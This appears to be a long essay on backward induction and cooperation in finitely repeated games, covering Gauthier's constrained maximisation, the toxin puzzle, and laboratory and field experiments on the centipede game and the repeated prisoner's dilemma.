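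The last round of the 100-round prisoner's dilemma is similar to the toxin puzzle. The other player has already cooperated 99 times and makes their last move at the same time as yours, so cooperating now cannot influence any of their choices. A person who thinks drinking the toxin would be pointless will also think it pointless to cooperate in round 100. Gauthier would answer that such a person could not have committed to cooperating and so would have been worse off from the start.

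His test distinguishes promises from threats. In Gagen's two-move game, Player 2 gets 3 by keeping a promise to copy Player 1 and would have got 2 without making the promise, so keeping it passes the test. If a chain store with one branch threatens a price war and the competitor enters anyway, the store gets 0 by fighting. It would have got 2 without making the threat, so carrying out the threat fails the test.

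The test can still be too lenient. Suppose a constrained maximiser learns that the other player will defect in the last round. Cooperating in that round would still bring a total of 99 × 2 = 198, far more than the 100 from having made no commitment, so the test does not exclude it. Cooperation is excluded because the player's plan is to cooperate only with someone who will do the same.

Two players might also follow a less demanding plan and cooperate for 99 rounds, then defect in the last. Each would get 199. Cooperating in the last round adds only 1 of the 100 that each player gains from the full plan. They would avoid that round, the hardest case for cooperation, but they would need the same resolve in round 99, when either could gain 1 by defecting early.

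### Recognising a plan-keeper

Gauthier's argument requires constrained maximisers to know whom they are dealing with. Let *r* be the share of them in the population, and suppose that everyone else is an ordinary maximiser. Consider one round of the dilemma. When two constrained maximisers meet, let *p* be the probability that they recognise each other and cooperate. Otherwise both defect. When one of them meets an ordinary maximiser, let *q* be the probability that they mistakenly trust that person and cooperate. With the payoffs used here, the averages are

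constrained maximiser: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

ordinary maximiser: 1 + 2*rq*.

Constrained maximisers do better than ordinary maximisers if *p*/*q* is above 1 + 1/*r*, where *p* is the chance that they recognise each other, *q* is the chance that they mistake an ordinary maximiser for one of their own, and *r* is their share of the population. If they are half the population, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they make that mistake. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, they average 1.3 and the ordinary maximisers average 1.2. If they trust everyone, *p* and *q* are both 1, and the ordinary maximisers always do better.

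In the repeated dilemma, players may be unable to tell from earlier rounds whether the other player will keep to a plan to cooperate. If cooperation earns trust, an ordinary maximiser will imitate someone who keeps to the plan until close to the end. After 99 rounds of cooperation, one player may intend to finish the plan and the other to defect. Gauthier answers that people are translucent, meaning that others can partly detect their dispositions by means other than past moves in the game.

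Even perfect recognition would show only that a player benefits from having the disposition. A player whom others have correctly recognised as a constrained maximiser could still gain 1 by defecting. Critics of Gauthier have put this as a dilemma. If the player can still abandon the disposition in the last round, doing so seems rational. If the player cannot, cooperating in that round no longer looks like a choice, and the player resembles one of Nemoto and Gagen's copiers or Tennenholtz's programs.

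### A rational choice or a changed preference?

A simpler explanation is that plan-keepers care about keeping their word. Suppose cooperating with someone who also cooperates is worth an extra 1.5 to them. In the last round, mutual cooperation then brings each player 3.5, while defecting against a cooperator brings 3. This makes cooperation a best reply to cooperation without any special theory of plans. But the original payoffs were supposed to include everything the players care about, so this is a different game. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of its last round, so backward induction no longer gives a single path.

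We can tell the two explanations apart by imagining a computer that enters the players' moves and occasionally makes a mistake. If it changed their last move from cooperation to defection, a resolute player with the original preferences would be glad, because they would get 3 instead of 2 without breaking their resolution, while a player who cared about honouring the plan would be sorry.

Some philosophers think a person can keep to a plan without any such change in preferences. In *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, Cohen and Handfield (2010) count resolve, the ability to maintain one's intentions, as a separate rational capacity. On their account, a person can be weak-willed without acting against their better judgment. *Resolution and Resolve*, an essay on resisting temptation, warns moral philosophers against uncritically adopting the assumptions of economists' rational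 choice theory.

Someone who gives in to temptation and breaks a resolution to have only one drink may regret it the next morning. Michael Bratman uses such later regret to explain why people should keep some resolutions but need not drink Kavka's toxin. But a player who defects in round 100 finishes with 201 instead of 200 and, judging by the payoffs, has nothing to regret. Being able to keep a resolution also does not make it worth keeping.

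### Evidence and evaluation

Considering the game "as a whole" can mean two things, and a player can do either without the other. Players may use everything that has happened as evidence about what will happen next, or they may judge a move by the value of the plan it belongs to, including the part they have already carried out.

As in Pettit and Sugden's argument, Player 1 may cooperate in round 99 because 98 rounds of cooperation suggest that Player 2 will probably reward that move in round 100. Player 1 then uses the whole history as evidence but still compares moves only by what will follow them.

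The same method leads to defection in round 100, because evidence of Player 2's goodwill raises the expected payoffs of both moves by the same amount. Rosenthal likewise used backward induction to determine players' choices without restricting their forecasts of later moves.

The possible combinations lead to different behaviour in the repeated dilemma:

| | Compares only what can still follow | Judges the plan from the start |
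|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the same forecast after every history** | Defects in every round | May keep cooperating with a constant defector |
| **Uses the history as evidence** | May cooperate early, but defects in the last round | Can cooperate to the end with another plan-keeper |

Nemoto and Gagen want to justify cooperation even in the last round. If each player can still choose freely in that round and neither choice affects the other, evidence from the first 99 rounds cannot justify cooperating. They would have to defend something like Gauthier's standard, by which 200 is good enough because the player would otherwise have had 100, even though 201 is available.

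## Do people follow the path, and does it matter if they do not?

Real players rarely follow the backward-induction path. Most continue at the start of the centipede game, and many cooperate for most of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Critics of backward induction often cite these results, but experimenters control only the money that players can win. The prediction that players will stop or defect at once also assumes that they care only about their own winnings, expect the other player to choose rationally later, and treat that player's choice as independent of their own.

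Behaviour at the end of a game is the easiest to interpret. A selfish player at the last move of the centipede doesn't need to predict what the other will do, so continuing there suggests either a mistake or some concern for the other player. A player who continues earlier may be selfish and just expect the other to continue too.

### The centipede in the laboratory

McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first such experiment (*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, 1992), in which students played for a growing pile of money. Player 1 stopped at the first move in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of games with higher stakes, according to EconPort, an economics teaching site. A Caltech magazine article reports that only one of the 138 students took the money at every opportunity, and that nine continued even at the fourth and last move.

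McKelvey and Palfrey suggest that each player thinks there is a small chance the other is an altruist. A selfish player then has a reason to continue early on, much as a rational player imitates tit for tat in the model by Kreps and colleagues. In this explanation, players can still reason backwards, but they are unsure of each other's payoffs.

Later experiments with chess players used these payoffs, in dollars:

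| Move | Who chooses | Payoffs from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 4, 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 2, 8 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 16, 4 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 8, 32 |
| 5 | Player 1 | 64, 16 |
| 6 | Player 2 | 32, 128 |

If Player 2 continues at the sixth move, the payoffs are (256, 64). Player 2 gives up $64 and Player 1 gains $224, so Player 2 will continue if they value a dollar for Player 1 at more than about 29 cents of their own.

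Before that, a selfish player needs only a little optimism to continue. If Player 2 will continue at the second move with probability *c*, Player 1 gets an average of 2 + 14*c* by continuing at the first move and stopping at the third. This is better than the 4 from stopping immediately if *c* is above 1/7, and the threshold is the same at every move up to the fifth.

### Chess players

Chess trains people to reason backwards, so expert players should be good at finding the solution. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped at the first move, as did all the Grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title. Those who stopped to maximise their winnings must have been very sure that their opponent would stop too. Even if second movers had continued 31% of the time, as first movers did, a first mover would have won $6.34 on average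 by continuing.

The working-paper version of *Field Centipedes* reports a laboratory experiment in which the backward-induction outcome was ten times as common when students played chess players as when they played each other. The payoffs were the same, so the students seem to have responded to their beliefs about their opponents. They may have expected chess players to be more rational, less generous or both.

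In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the field experiment with 206 players at two American chess tournaments and got a very different result. Player 1 stopped at the first move in only 3.9% of 102 games, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did so. Of the 19 players who reached the last move, seven continued and gave up $64.

The same people also played a game that tests backward reasoning more directly. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who reaches 90 is sure to win, because the opponent must then leave a total between 91 and 99. The same argument applies to 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. Generosity and beliefs about the opponent hardly matter, because one player wins everything and the winning strategy works against any opponent.

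In 57% of pairs, a player reached a total of 10, from which they could force a win, and never made a mistake afterwards. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. Only 13% of pairs solved this version at the first opportunity. Even chess players may fail to apply backward induction to an unfamiliar problem.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede, and none stopped at the first move. They could clearly reason backwards, so a failure to do that doesn't explain why they continued. Levitt and colleagues point out that continuing paid well, since first movers who continued averaged $44.85, compared with the $4 they would have got by stopping.

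It remains unclear why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Levitt and colleagues note that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing in advance to draw a game or to share prize money. One Grandmaster explained his choice in the centipede game by saying of his unseen opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue." If one group expects opponents to stop and the other expects them to continue, players in both groups can be maximising their winnings.

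### Moves and plans

Kohlberg and Mertens argued that a solution should depend only on the table of plans and payoffs, but people's choices in experiments sometimes depend on more than that. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had the same people play six centipede games in three ways: choosing move by move, choosing a move in advance for every history, and choosing in advance only where they would first stop. People stopped later when they chose only a stopping point. The results of the other two methods did not differ significantly in five of the six games.

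Hu and colleagues explain this with a model in which people differ in how far they reason and the least sophisticated choose at random. In the three-move centipede, a Player 1 who chooses at random stops at once half the time when choosing move by move. The chance is also 1/2 when choosing from the four full strategies, because two of them begin by stopping. It falls to 1/3 when choosing from the three plans in the table of stopping points, because only one of them begins by stopping. More sophisticated players who expect others to stop later have a reason to continue longer themselves. The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but it must also allow for random errors to explain the size of the effect in different games. These results count against the assumption that players expect one another to be fully rational.

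### How cooperation starts and breaks down

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives players more chances to learn. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 212 students in New York play it 20 or 30 times, with a new randomly chosen partner each time. Each game lasted four or eight rounds. In every version, two players who both cooperated got 51 points each, and two who both defected got 39 each. A lone defector got 63 points and a lone cooperator 22 in the easy version, compared with 87 and 5 in the difficult version.

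Backward induction yields constant defection in all four cases, but the students' behaviour varied widely:

| Version | Belief needed to cooperate | Round one, games 1–15 | Round one, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

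The last three columns give the percentage of choices that were cooperative. The second column compares two plans: always defecting, and cooperating until the other player defects. It gives the probability with which the other player must be using the second plan for both plans to do equally well on average. With the payoffs used earlier and *N* rounds, this probability is 1/(*N* − 1), or 1/3 for four rounds and 1/9 for ten.

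The difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game require the same belief. Backward induction takes twice as many steps in the longer game, yet Embrey and colleagues found no significant difference in first-round cooperation between the two. Players therefore seem to cooperate more in long games mainly because cooperation is worth more there. This result counts against Nash's explanation that people cannot reason back through so many moves, at least in games this short.

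Almost nobody cooperated in the last round of the later games, which fits the assumption of selfish payoffs. In the easy eight-round game, players then learned to defect earlier. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round of first defection became about one round earlier for every ten games played. Meanwhile, first-round cooperation increased.

Embrey and colleagues attribute both trends to learning. At first, many players switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. Most later settled on cooperating until a certain round, as long as the other player did too, and defecting from then on. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a plan rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. Players defect less in the early rounds as they learn to follow this kind of plan, but they also plan to defect sooner as they learn what other players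 plan to do.

This helps to reconcile earlier studies that Embrey and colleagues review. Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that players of a ten-round dilemma intended to defect at round 9.2 on average in their 13th game and at round 7.4 in their 25th. James Andreoni and John Miller found in 1993 that the average first defection moved later with experience, from round 1.5 to round 5.5. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and found that players increasingly adopted plans of this kind in every experiment with games longer than two rounds.

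Andreoni and Miller also tested the role of beliefs directly. Players cooperated more when they knew there was a 50% chance that their opponent was a computer playing tit for tat. In another experiment, described by Embrey and colleagues, John Kagel and Peter McGee had teams of two choose each move together and recorded their discussions. Teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round earlier, but did not consider that their opponents might be planning to do the same. They worked through the backward-induction argument one step at a time, relying on experience rather than common knowledge of rationality.

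More rounds also make a last-minute defection less valuable relative to the whole game. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let players change their moves at any time during a 60-second game. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions, but less than half that when they divided the game into eight rounds. With one-second rounds, cooperation approached the level in the continuous game.

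Backward induction still yields constant defection with 60 rounds. But if we scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation throughout is always worth 2 and constant defection 1, regardless of the number of rounds, then defecting only in the last round gains 1/8 with 8 rounds and 1/60 with 60. The economist Roy Radner proposed in the 1980s that players may ignore such a small gain if they are content to come very close to the highest possible payoff. The result therefore casts doubt on another premise, that players will act on any advantage, however small.

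### A month of repeated games

If players keep learning to defect earlier, cooperation might eventually disappear. Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games with a learning model. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation was still declining but stayed above 80%. It soon fell below 10% in the other three versions.

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) followed real players for much longer in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Ninety-four people played up to 400 ten-round games online over 20 consecutive weekdays. The payoffs were double those of the dilemma used here, plus 1, so the incentives were the same. Players defected earlier and earlier for about a week, then the pattern stabilised. Overall, players cooperated in more than 84% of their choices.

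The reason appears to be that 36 of the 94 players almost never defected first, even though they earned less than the others every day from the second day on. If such players made up 40% of the total, two of them would meet in 16% of games, which matches the 15–20% of games in which nobody defected.

These players can stop the unravelling. Suppose that 40% of players never defect first and the rest defect from round 7. Over the last five rounds, a selfish player who defects from round 6 earns a total of 7. One who waits until round 10 earns 11 against a player who never defects first and 5 against anyone else, an average of 7.4, so waiting is better. In the simulations by Mao and colleagues, cooperation unravelled all the way to round one only when players who never defect first made up less than about 10% of the population.

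Their behaviour looks like evidence against selfish payoffs, and some mentioned fairness or the other player's welfare in a survey afterwards. Others said that cooperation was in their own interest because the experiment lasted so long. Each player stayed in a group of fewer than 60 people and played 375 games on average, so they must have met many partners several times, although they could not recognise them. A player who hoped to keep the whole group cooperative could therefore see round ten as part of a longer game.

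### Knowing the other player's move

The assumption of independence needs a different kind of test. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, had 80 Princeton students play a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against different opponents. Sometimes the students learned the opponent's move before choosing. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006), in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*, found similar rates of 9%, 16% and 34% in the same three conditions.

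Generosity can explain why some students cooperated when they knew their opponent had, but not why students cooperated most when they did not know the opponent's move. The opponent had either cooperated or defected. If students had considered each possibility and treated the opponent's move as fixed, their cooperation rate without the information should have been between the 3% and 16% observed when they knew the move.

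Some players may have treated their own choice as evidence about the opponent's, as evidential reasoners do. Learning the opponent's move removes that reason to cooperate. Shafir and Tversky also suggest that people often fail to think through each possibility when they are uncertain. If either explanation is right, some players do not use the dominance argument that starts backward induction in the last round. Neither explanation shows that one player's choice affects the other's, or that acting as if it did would be rational.

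### What a departure can refute

Aumann's theorem and the proof that the repeated dilemma has only one Nash path apply only to players who satisfy certain assumptions. People who cooperate depart from the path because at least one of those assumptions is false of them, so their behavior doesn't refute either result.

An experiment could not prove the claim about ideal players either, because even if everyone defected in every round, they might do so out of habit or distrust. Binmore's objection concerns what rational players should believe after a move they were certain nobody would make, and observing people's actual beliefs does not settle that question.

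Experiments can show that the assumptions are false in a particular setting. In the tournament games of Levitt and colleagues, some players gave up $64 at the last move. So it could not have been common knowledge in those games that everyone would maximise their own winnings, and a player who stopped at once on that basis would have been relying on a false assumption.

Such a mistake can greatly reduce a player's payoff. Suppose that in a ten-round dilemma 40% of players never defect first and the rest defect from round 8, roughly as in the experiment by Mao and colleagues. A player who defects in every round gets 3 in the first round and 9 over the other nine, for a total of 12. A player who cooperates for six rounds and then defects gets 12 over those six rounds, 3 in round 7 and 3 over the last three, for a total of 18 against either kind of opponent. A selfish player can find the second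 plan by working backwards from the last round, using a forecast based on how people actually play.
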